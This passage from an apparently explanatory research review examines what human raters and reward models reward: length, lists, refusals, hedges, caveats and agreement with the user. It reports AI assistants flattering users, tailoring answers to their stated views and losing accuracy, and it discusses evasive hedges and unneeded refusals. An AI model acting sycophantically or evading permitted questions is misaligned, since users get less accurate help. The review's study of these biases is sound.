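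Expressions of uncertainty also had different effects in different datasets, partly because the features combine them with other traits. In HH-RLHF, the feature covers both admitting uncertainty and dodging the question. On Chatbot Arena, cautious and noncommittal framing lowered the win rate by 21 points. PRISM raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering (−10), but they also disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8). In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the person's circumstances made almost no difference (+1). These results suggest that raters object to hedges that replace an answer, but they don't show how raters judge a useful answer that includes a caveat.

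In the full lists, some attributes that seldom differ between answers still weigh heavily when they do, which counts against the claim that raters neglect such attributes. In PRISM, only 2% of pairs differed in whether an answer lacked substantive information about Israel and Palestine, yet lacking it lowered the win rate by 18 points. Across the 23 PRISM features with reliable descriptions, the size of the effect has almost no correlation with how often the feature differs (0.02, calculated from the published figures). But a one-word reply or a missing answer is hard to overlook, and the method may never have picked out attributes that are easy to miss, such as a warning in the last sentence.

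### Relabelling a thousand comparisons

The largest effect on Chatbot Arena was the penalty for refusing. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate responses to toxic requests, while the other answer often supplied unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowered the win rate, by 14 points, and this effect remained after the researchers excluded all pairs with an explicit refusal.

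They then trained a reward model on the Chatbot Arena data and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The model chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, and performance on the other parts of the benchmark, such as mathematics and instruction following, did not change detectably.

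In this case the reward model had learned the users' preference about refusals well, rather than neglecting it, but that preference was wrong by the benchmark's standard. The reversed labels made up a small part of a dataset that Movva and colleagues drew from releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, so a reward model can learn a good deal about an attribute from relatively few pairs if the attribute is obvious in them and the labels agree. However, the repaired model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and Movva and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with it. Relabelling also replaces the raters' judgement with the researchers', which is easier to defend for toxic content than for tone.

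### Ratings in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023 from crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about what they wanted from an AI system and then held up to seven conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message and the participant scored every answer. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words, but the best and worst scores in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

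Chen and colleagues computed their twelve features from the text alone. Seven were proxies for attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised names per 100 words. The other five, including length and formatting, had no counterpart in the survey. They compared answers to the same message using a regression that adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows eight of the twelve features and the effect, in rating points, of a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

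| Feature | Average effect | Standard deviation of the effect between people | Did people differ detectably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 4.39 | Yes |
| Relevance to the message | 3.69 | 1.90 | No |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | 3.43 | Yes |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 1.97 | Yes |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 2.72 | Yes |
| Numbers and names | −0.51 | 2.42 | Yes |
| Praise and validation phrases | 0.09 | 0.14 | No |
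| Caution phrases | 0.05 | 0.99 | No |

Length had the largest effect, although nobody had asked participants about it. Its effect grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in the length of the participant's message, and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. The penalty for refusals shrank by 1.18 points on controversial topics, where participants may have expected some reticence.

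All twelve features together explain only a modest part of the ratings. Which model wrote an answer and where the answer appeared account for 19.5% of the variation within conversations. Adding the features raises this to 25.6%, which leaves about three quarters unexplained. Some of the rest must come from inconsistency, because people don't always give the same answer the same score, and some from attributes that the features don't capture, including accuracy. If one model was usually more accurate than another and participants rewarded it, the regression would have attributed the effect to the model's identity rather than to any feature of its text.

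Other datasets give broadly similar results for length but not for refusals. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have only limited influence on their own. In its data, refusals hardly distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones, whereas Chatbot Arena raters strongly penalized them.

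### What people say they want

In the survey, participants rated the importance of each attribute from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factual content 89 and safety 81, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings, and found that the result depended on how they measured the attribute.

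Participants' stated priorities did not detectably predict their ratings when attributes were measured by text features. Those who gave safety a high priority did not detectably reward caution phrases more, and the average effect of stated priorities across the seven attributes was 0.00 points in a statistical model that included all the measures together. Chen and colleagues then replaced the text features with each AI model's reputation for each attribute, such as safety or factuality. They calculated these reputations from half of the participants, who had rated their favourite answer on each attribute after each conversation, and used them to predict the other half's ratings. The average effect was 0.85 points with this measure. Participants who cared more about an attribute gave higher scores to models that other people considered strong on it.

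General quality doesn't fully explain this result. When Chen and colleagues mismatched attributes, for example by pairing one person's interest in safety with the models' reputation for creativity, the average effect fell to about zero. The effect for matched attributes shrank to 0.29 points but remained positive after they removed the part of each reputation that all the attributes shared. Even before this adjustment, the effect was small compared with the 5.56 points for length.

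One likely reason for the difference is that the text features don't measure what participants mean by the words in the survey. The number of caution phrases in an answer had essentially no relation to how safe participants considered it, and how many numbers and names it contained had almost none to how factual it seemed. Longer answers seemed more factual, and answers with lists seemed more helpful. A participant could sincerely say that they value factual answers and then reward length, because length helps make an answer seem factual to them. Length is a good guide only if the longer answers contained more correct information, which PRISM can't show.

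Another possible reason is that reputations are less noisy than a count of phrases in a single answer, because they average many people's perceptions. Chen and colleagues tried a measure between the two, a combination of all twelve features chosen to predict how participants perceived each attribute. Its effect was 0.33 points, which was not reliably distinguishable from the effect of either other measure. It also predicted new participants' perceptions only weakly.

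Concrete requests were more informative about length. Participants who asked more often for shorter rather than longer answers in other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in how often they asked. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, which rules out that participants were merely explaining a score they had just given. The rules for detecting these requests found only about a fifth of them, so the figures describe people who complained explicitly.

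Participants also explained why they chose their favourite answer. Their reasons closely tracked how well they thought the answer did on the attribute they named, but were almost unrelated to the measured features. A developer who asked raters for reasons would therefore learn that they wanted "factual" answers, but might never learn that length was affecting their scores.

### What a weight near zero means

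Caution phrases had an average effect of 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16. The true average for this measure is probably between about −0.3 and 0.4, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the small effect. Raters may give caution little weight, some may reward it while others punish it, or counting phrases may be a poor way to measure caution.

PRISM participants sometimes had opposite preferences. Numbers and names had an average effect of −0.51 points, but the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 2.42. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 42% of participants rewarded numbers and names and 58% marked them down. Raters in Community Alignment also differ, with most strongly favouring lists but an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs, according to Movva and colleagues.

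People show less sign of a split over caution phrases. Chen and colleagues estimated a standard deviation between people of about one point, which they could not distinguish from zero. A second method that makes fewer assumptions allows a standard deviation as large as 4.5 points, so the data don't rule out opposed preferences. The evidence for variation between situations is firmer. The weight on caution phrases rose by about half a point for each standard deviation increase in the length of the participant's message, so it was probably slightly positive for long messages and slightly negative for short ones.

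Most of the problem seems to be the measure. Its list of phrases includes "be careful", "risk", "safely", "it is important to note" and advice to consult somebody. A history answer about the risks of a military campaign would count as cautious. The paracetamol warning from earlier might not, because a writer can word it without any of the listed phrases. The measure also counts needed and needless cautions together, and their effects may cancel out. Caution phrases also had no relation to perceived safety, which again suggests that the measure is at fault.

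By comparison, some weights near zero in Community Alignment probably do reflect indifference. Avoiding the subject of food had an average effect of 0.02, on a scale where the preference against paragraphs is −0.37. The effect varied little between raters, so the average describes most people reasonably well. Such indifference would not be neglect, because whether an answer mentions food rarely matters.

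Judging whether a low weight amounts to neglect requires an outside standard, and none of these figures includes one. To test whether raters neglected warnings in PRISM, somebody who hadn't seen the ratings would have to mark which questions needed a warning and which answers gave a correct one. Chen and colleagues propose independent annotation of factual correctness and of whether caution was appropriate. Without such annotation, the near-zero weight shows only that raters didn't reward stock phrases about caution, and they may still have valued good warnings highly.

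### Agreement with the user

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), examined whether raters reward agreement with their own views. It first showed that five AI assistants tailored their answers to the user. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and a user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by as much as 27%. Since human feedback had shaped all five assistants, the researchers then looked for a cause in that feedback.

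"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzes 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 attributes, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on these comparisons predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on held-out pairs, close to the roughly 72% achieved by a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single attribute changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

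These 23 attributes almost matched a large reward model, whereas the features of Movva and colleagues recovered only 30% of the reward model's signal on HH-RLHF. The comparison is loose because the studies used different samples and measures. A plausible explanation for the gap is that GPT-4 read the question along with the answers, while the features of Movva and colleagues came from the answers alone. Truthfulness and agreement with the user both depend on what the user asked or said. When Movva and colleagues gave a predictor information about how the question and answers interact, its score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

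Sharma and colleagues' regression was poorly suited to finding rare attributes. Its prior, which acts much like the lasso penalty, assumed that each weight was probably close to zero. Suppose that only one answer contains a certain caveat in 2% of the 15,000 pairs, or 300 pairs, and that the caveat is unrelated to the other attributes. The most probable value of its weight is then exactly zero unless raters choose the answer with the caveat in more than 83% of those 300 pairs. The caveat in the earlier worked example, which won 82% of the time, would have been missed. For an attribute that differs in half of the pairs, a win rate just above 51% is enough for a nonzero weight. The absence of rare attributes from the top of their list is therefore no evidence that raters ignored them.

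Later work has narrowed the finding about agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data don't uniformly encourage flattery, but can encourage agreement depending on the topic and how the ratings were collected.

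Results from PRISM and the other datasets fit this more limited account. Praise and validation phrases had almost no effect on PRISM ratings (0.09 points), though phrases such as "great question" are a crude measure of agreement. Answers that took a critical stance and emphasised negative consequences won more often on Reddit and less often in Community Alignment. Training on Community Alignment ratings would therefore encourage an assistant to be agreeable more than training on Reddit votes would.

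### What correlational weights can show

All of these weights come from answers that differed in many ways at once. In Community Alignment, stressing environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, probably because the remarks were irrelevant rather than because raters cared little about the environment. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found answers that raised sustainability in response to requests for help choosing a formal outfit or building a website. The dataset contains too little evidence to show how raters would judge the same remark in reply to a question about heating a house.

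Length is harder to interpret, because longer answers may also be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs constructed to differ in quality. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the better output was also the longer one, so the raters' choices could not show whether they preferred quality or length. They picked the better and longer output 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated outputs of controlled length and had returning raters judge the pairs again, but concluded that their analysis still did not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. In PRISM, the effect of length fell from 5.56 points to 1.84 when participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation. Answers from one model presumably differ less in quality, so the drop would fit the view that length is partly a sign of quality, but the answers may also differ less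 in length.

Correlations are better suited to predicting what a reward model will learn. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that didn't influence raters. If HH-RLHF raters disliked unhelpful evasions, and those evasions usually expressed uncertainty, a reward model could learn to penalise uncertainty in all answers, including those that needed it. So the weights in this section are reasonable evidence about the training signal, even where they are weak evidence about people's values.

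These studies are weak evidence about how human raters weigh accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed the questions whose answers would have been easiest to check, partly because they expected correctness to dominate raters' choices there and thought embeddings were unlikely to capture it. Chen and colleagues counted numbers and names, which a false answer can contain just as easily as a true one. Sharma and colleagues found that raters favored truthful answers, but they used GPT-4 to judge which answer was more truthful and did not independently check the facts. If the same confident style swayed both GPT-4 and the raters, some of the apparent reward for truth could be a reward for sounding right.

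## Accuracy errors and caveats in human ratings

Testing whether raters neglect accuracy requires someone else to check the facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* and found that raters miss most factual errors, especially in confidently worded answers. By contrast, raters readily notice when an answer hedges. Hedged answers lose slightly more often than they win, but it is unclear whether raters dislike the hedging itself or the evasiveness that often comes with it.

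### Ten kinds of error

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 answers to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten types of error. A different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A lasso regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

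Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the request had much smaller weights, and four kinds of error had none. The table lists all ten kinds of error, with the share of answers in which crowdworkers reported each one, averaged over the five sources of answers.

| Error | Share of answers | Points the lasso subtracts from the weight |
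|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6.0% | 0.2 |
| Misstating information in the request | 5.7% | 0.2 |
| Irrelevance | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| Repetition | 2.8% | 0.4 |
| Wrong format or length | 2.6% | 0.4 |
| Refusing a reasonable request | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Self-contradiction | 1.6% | 0.7 |
| Bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% | 0.9 |
| Overstepping a chatbot's role, such as offering to make a call | 0.7% | 1.5 |
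| Harmful content | 0.3% | 3.6 |

The four errors with no weight were the rarest. (Hosking and colleagues put them at under 1% of answers, slightly lower than the averages above for two of them.) The lasso's bias against rare attributes could have produced this result even if raters cared a great deal about these errors, so the zero weights don't show that raters neglect rare attributes. The last column estimates the subtraction, assuming that the penalty has its usual definition and that the errors are unrelated to one another. By that estimate, harmful content would have received a weight of zero unless it lowered an answer's rating by more than 3.6 points, and the largest possible drop is 4.

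Refusal and factual error are more informative. Refusals were about a third as common as factual errors, and the penalty reduced their weight more, but they still had the largest weight. Raters can therefore punish a rare fault severely when it is obvious. Factual errors were the most common fault in the table, and subtracting 0.2 points can't hide a large effect, so rarity doesn't explain their small weight.

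A small weight on factual errors could mean that raters consider them unimportant or don't notice them. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because the people who gave the ratings were not the people who looked for errors. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals. Crowdworkers who checked the same answers had an agreement score of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

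Raters also let their general impression of an answer affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong requests. They told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in the mismatched answers. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer and then see errors that fit it.

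### Errors behind a confident tone

If a bad impression makes people see errors, a confident tone might make them miss some. Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction, hidden from the raters, to the model's input. One instruction asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer, another for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive one, and two others for simple or complex language. The researchers collected 1,500 answers and checked 300 of them for errors themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

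| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers | Misstatements found by crowdworkers | Misstatements found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

In ordinary answers, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did, and in assertive answers about an eleventh as many. Crowdworkers reported the most errors in cautious answers, but the researchers found the fewest there, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

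The researchers' sample works out at only about 60 answers per instruction, so the differences between their own rates could easily be due to chance. So could the gap between 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, but the gaps for ordinary and assertive answers are too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased.

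A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was. These ratings had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality, compared with 0.53 for the complexity of the language. Hosking and colleagues caution that the influence could run either way, since a good answer may seem more assertive. Their instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

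Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, separated the two by changing only the wording. They showed each of 800 people an image, a short description of a social situation, and one AI-written explanation of why the conduct in it was or wasn't acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and in others the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. They randomly assigned each explanation a tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "obvious". Each person then said whether the explanation contained an error.

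People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The difference between hedged and neutral could be noise, but the drop for confident wording is statistically reliable. Errors were no rarer in the confident explanations, so the wording made people less likely to report them.

Other cues can have a similar effect. In experiments led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, people had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate (UC Irvine, 2025). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions depended more on how certain the AI system was (12% of the relevant variation) than on whether its advice was correct (3%). If raters respond the same way, longer or more confident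 answers can get higher ratings without being more accurate.

### The cost of checking

Raters may miss errors because looking for them takes too long. Hosking and colleagues told their error-checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for every kind of error. Workers who gave only overall ratings earned £0.30 a pair, which implies less than a minute and a half. Neither is enough time to verify many facts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that time pressure leads raters to rely on superficial features, and recommends collecting separate ratings for each quality or telling raters what to prioritise.

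Asking people to look for errors seems to change their ratings. Hosking and colleagues also had the error-checkers give an overall score, and these scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the scores of people who hadn't checked for errors. Part of this may be because the same person made both judgements, so a low opinion of an answer could have influenced both. But if some of it comes from paying attention to errors, raters care about errors more than their ordinary ratings suggest.

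Raters may also give too little attention to the answer they reject. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking on people reading pairs of answers, and found that they re-read the answer they chose more than the one they rejected. The paper suggests that they were confirming the quality of their choice rather than verifying the faults of the other answer. They may instead have lingered on the answer they liked.

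The effort of checking is unlikely to fully explain why raters miss errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people correct labels that an AI system had already filled in, a task in which ignoring an error saves work. They under-reported errors only slightly, and offering extra pay to the best performers made no meaningful difference. Effort doesn't explain the results of Park and colleagues either, because a confident explanation takes no longer to check than a hedged one with the same content. Raters short of time probably have to decide which claims to doubt, and confident wording gives them less reason to doubt any.

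People are especially likely to overlook missing information. Park and colleagues found that people reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. Since 15.5% reported an error in explanations that had none, some of the reports about missing steps must come from guesswork or general suspicion. People who missed an error of any kind trusted the AI about as much as people who read a sound explanation.

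The long paracetamol answer has the same kind of fault. Unlike participants in this experiment, raters who supply preference data compare two answers, so they may read the warning in one and realise that the other lacks it. None of these studies tested whether the comparison helps. The 39% figure also doesn't carry over directly to medical warnings, because the missing steps were parts of moral arguments, and some were perhaps too obvious to need stating.

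*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also recommends letting raters say that they are unsure, so that developers don't mistake a guess for a preference. But raters may rarely use that option. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), more than a third of people declined to answer a question without help, but hardly anyone did when they could consult an AI tool, even if its advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. Those people were answering questions rather than comparing answers, but two fluent answers may give a rater similar false confidence.

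### How people respond to hedges

Caveats include expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and specific warnings, such as the one about cold remedies. Most of the evidence concerns expressions of uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied what people do when an AI system hedges and whether raters choose hedged answers, and the results for the two questions differ.

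In the first study, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later. They relied on about 90% of answers that opened confidently and about 90% of plain answers, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt. They chose to look up about 90% of answers that opened with a hedge. People therefore took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

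New groups of participants then played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, people made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the system gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. People got 76% of decisions right in the rounds with misleading wording and only 86% in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. When the system instead hedged five correct answers, people did worse at first, getting 66% right, but recovered to 98%.

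Steyvers's experiments also suggest that well-placed hedges help, because people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. The effect of a given phrase depends on the language too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that bilingual speakers were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more routine in Japanese, so a reader has less reason to take it as a warning.

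Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of certainty. This is consistent with the reliance experiment, where plain answers did as well as confident ones.

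The bias is small. From these figures, a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time, or slightly less often excluding pairs in which both texts hedged. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a weight of roughly −0.1, compared with +1.5 in the earlier worked example. The weight should be positive for useful hedges, but it is far too weak to suggest that raters reject hedged answers on principle. One of the four datasets also appears from its name to be synthetic, so some of its verdicts may not come from people.

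### Dislike or evasion

Zhou and colleagues didn't report whether the hedged texts were correct or answered the question, or whether the hedges were justified. So their 47% could reflect a dislike of hedging or a reasonable objection to evasive answers.

The evidence that people dislike hedging comes mainly from Hosking and colleagues, whose cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings. Park and colleagues found some evidence against it. Their hedged explanations scored 2.56 out of 7 for trust and 3.70 for agreement, compared with 2.70 and 3.85 for neutral ones, and tone had no statistically detectable effect on either measure. Caution phrases also had a near-zero effect in PRISM, which gives little sign of a strong general dislike, although that measure was crude. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment didn't compare explanations side by side, so people may still prefer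 the unhedged one when they have a choice.

Raters may have marked cautious answers down for evading the question rather than for expressing humility. The instruction to be cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and raters punished refusal more than any other error. Leaving out refusals doesn't completely solve the problem, because an answer can avoid a question without declining it. When Hosking and colleagues asked one model how to make sloe gin, the ordinary version gave a recipe, while the cautious version said it knew little about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater could mark this answer down without objecting to its humility. The HH-RLHF feature that mixes uncertainty with deflection has the same ambiguity.

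Even if raters are indifferent to hedges, a small share of evasive answers could produce the result of Zhou and colleagues. Suppose that hedged answers win 50% of the time when they address the question and 35% of the time when they are evasive, which is about the rate for refusals on Chatbot Arena. If a fifth of the hedged texts were evasive, hedged texts as a whole would win 47% of the time. The actual share could be higher or lower, so this doesn't show that evasion is the cause, but the data are consistent with raters having no dislike of hedges.

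### When a caveat deserves a lower rating

Even a rater who dislikes a particular hedge may be right to do so. The scoring rule in the trivia game can be generalised to show when. Suppose that relying on a correct answer gains the reader one unit, relying on a wrong answer costs $L$ units, and looking it up gains nothing. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, relying on it is worthwhile when

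$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

In the trivia game, a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains ($L = 1$), so a reader should rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If an answer has a 95% chance of being correct, a hedge that sends the reader to look it up loses them 0.9 points on average, and a rater is right to penalise it. If $L$ is 19, the reader breaks even at 95%, and a hedge on any less certain answer is useful. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend matching a model's expressed confidence to the setting, with a looser standard for entertainment than for critical tasks.

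A general hedge such as "this may not be right for you" gives every reader a reason to doubt the dose. The warning about cold remedies keeps the same dose and explains what readers already taking a cold remedy need to change. Everyone else spends a few seconds reading it, so a penalty would be hard to justify in an answer to someone with a cold.

Raters often can't tell whether a hedge is justified. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece, and an AI system that can't see the target pattern picks one from 24. Participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each move. The system picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

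One group saw the system's original messages. For a second group, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece. For a third, they added the same descriptions and also hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For a fourth, they added the descriptions and hedged wherever the system's own estimate of its uncertainty was high. The three sets of messages with descriptions differed in average length by no more than about two words. The last column of the table applies the scoring rule from the trivia game to these results.

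| Messages | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Average points per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | −0.21 |
| With a description | 78.6% | 57.1% | −0.08 |
| With hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | +0.04 |
| With hedges where the system was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | −0.10 |

Hedging only the wrong moves was nearly as useful as letting people see the board, as a fifth group could. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty were no better than no hedges, because they appeared on 13 right moves as well as 29 wrong ones. Participants accepted those 13 right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% for people who saw the same descriptions without hedges. Poelitz and colleagues didn't test this drop separately, so they present it as descriptive only. It was at least as large as the drop on wrong moves, so participants seem to have reacted to the hedges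 whether or not the move was wrong.

This experiment comes closest to comparing warranted with unwarranted hedges, but it measured whether people would accept a move, not which message they would rate higher. If raters, like these participants, cannot tell useful hedges from useless ones, they will rate both alike. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn how much raters value hedging on average, but not when hedging is appropriate. Raters who know the right answer, or have time to find it, could supply that information.

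### Separating warranted from unwarranted caveats

A direct test would use two versions of the same answer, one with a caveat and one with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. Both versions would answer the question fully and make the same factual claims in the same tone. Specialists would decide beforehand which questions needed the caveat. The form of the caveat would also need to stay constant, since *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people agreed with an AI system more, and were more confident in their own answers, when it marked uncertainty for individual words rather than for whole relations between things.

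One group of raters would choose between the versions as they normally do. For another group, the researchers would highlight the caveat and explain the fact behind it. If the second group chose needed caveats much more often, ordinary raters must have missed the caveats or lacked the knowledge to value them. If both groups marked down needed caveats in complete answers, dislike would be the better explanation. If neither group did, the penalty for caveats in existing data probably comes from evasive answers. To check that, the researchers could add answers that avoid the question, half with a hedge and half without.

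Parts of this design already exist. Park and colleagues varied tone independently of errors, and Poelitz and colleagues matched message length and controlled which moves had hedges, but neither study asked people which of two answers was better. The main obstacle to combining these methods is the number of judgements needed. Detecting a 55% win rate for the version with the caveat would take about 800 independent judgements for each type of question, at the usual significance level and 80% power. Detecting a penalty as small as the one in Zhou and colleagues' data, where the win rate was 47%, would take about 2,200.

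## What reward models and AI judges do with the same attributes

People's choices vary, so comparing two versions of an answer takes hundreds of human judgements. A reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so a researcher can measure the effect of a hedge by scoring the answer with and without it. Researchers who ran this test found that reward models respond strongly to length, formatting, hedges, stated confidence and agreement with the user. In most of these cases, the model gives too much weight to an attribute that is easy to see, though sometimes it also gives less weight to one that is harder to see.

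### How a learned scorer departs from its raters

A reward model can weigh attributes exactly as its raters do and still behave more one-sidedly. Suppose raters choose the answer with a list over the one without 65.5% of the time. A model that has learned this scores the list version 0.64 points higher, so when nothing else differs, the model ranks the list version first every time. Only the size of the gap reflects the raters' doubts, and a test that records only the winner leaves it out.

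A model can also give too much weight to an attribute that is easy to detect because it correlates with one that is harder to detect. Suppose raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and formatting a weight of 0.2, both measured in standard deviations, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.5 because careful writers tend to be both tidy and accurate. A model that can't detect accuracy will fit the raters' verdicts best with a weight of about 0.6 on formatting, three times what raters give it. This model predicts raters' choices fairly well as long as the correlation holds, but it will overrate wrong answers that are neatly formatted.

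In the same example, the model gives accuracy no weight. The raters cared about accuracy, but the model couldn't detect it and attributed their preferences to formatting instead. A researcher who tests only formatting will find that its weight is too high but won't discover that accuracy has lost its weight. An attribute can also lose its weight because few pairs carry information about it, as the paracetamol example showed.

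### Editing one attribute at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness with the counterfactual method, which involves editing one attribute of an answer and scoring the answer again. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". The vague version replaces a few specific claims with many loose ones about weight, health and well-being.

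A language model made the edits, and such rewriting can change grammar or tone as well as the intended attribute. To reduce this problem, the researchers had the model rewrite each answer to add the attribute, then rewrite the result to remove it. They then compared the two rewrites, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each attribute and asked three people to choose between the versions in each pair. They report skew, the share of pairs in which a model ranks the edited version higher, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority choose different versions. They tested four reward models, all trained on one public collection of preference data, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

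The reward models ranked the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. On average across the five attributes, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. People mostly shared the models' preference for lists, disagreeing with them in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. Choosing at random would produce about the same result, so these scores carried no useful information about what people preferred. Each attribute had only 100 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

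People and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, but often in different pairs. The AI judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Choosing it that much more often than people is enough to show that they disagreed with people in at least a quarter of the pairs.

To see whether the training data could have taught these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one answer had list structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that matched the 54.4% rate would score the jargon answer only 0.18 points higher, but it would still prefer that answer in every pair where nothing else differed. Skew alone therefore can't show whether the reward models exaggerated the raters' preference for jargon or accurately learned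 a slight one.

The correlations suggest real exaggeration. On the edited pairs, having more of an attribute correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper describes the attributes as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but the difference in sign matters more, because people slightly marked down the edited versions that the model marked up.

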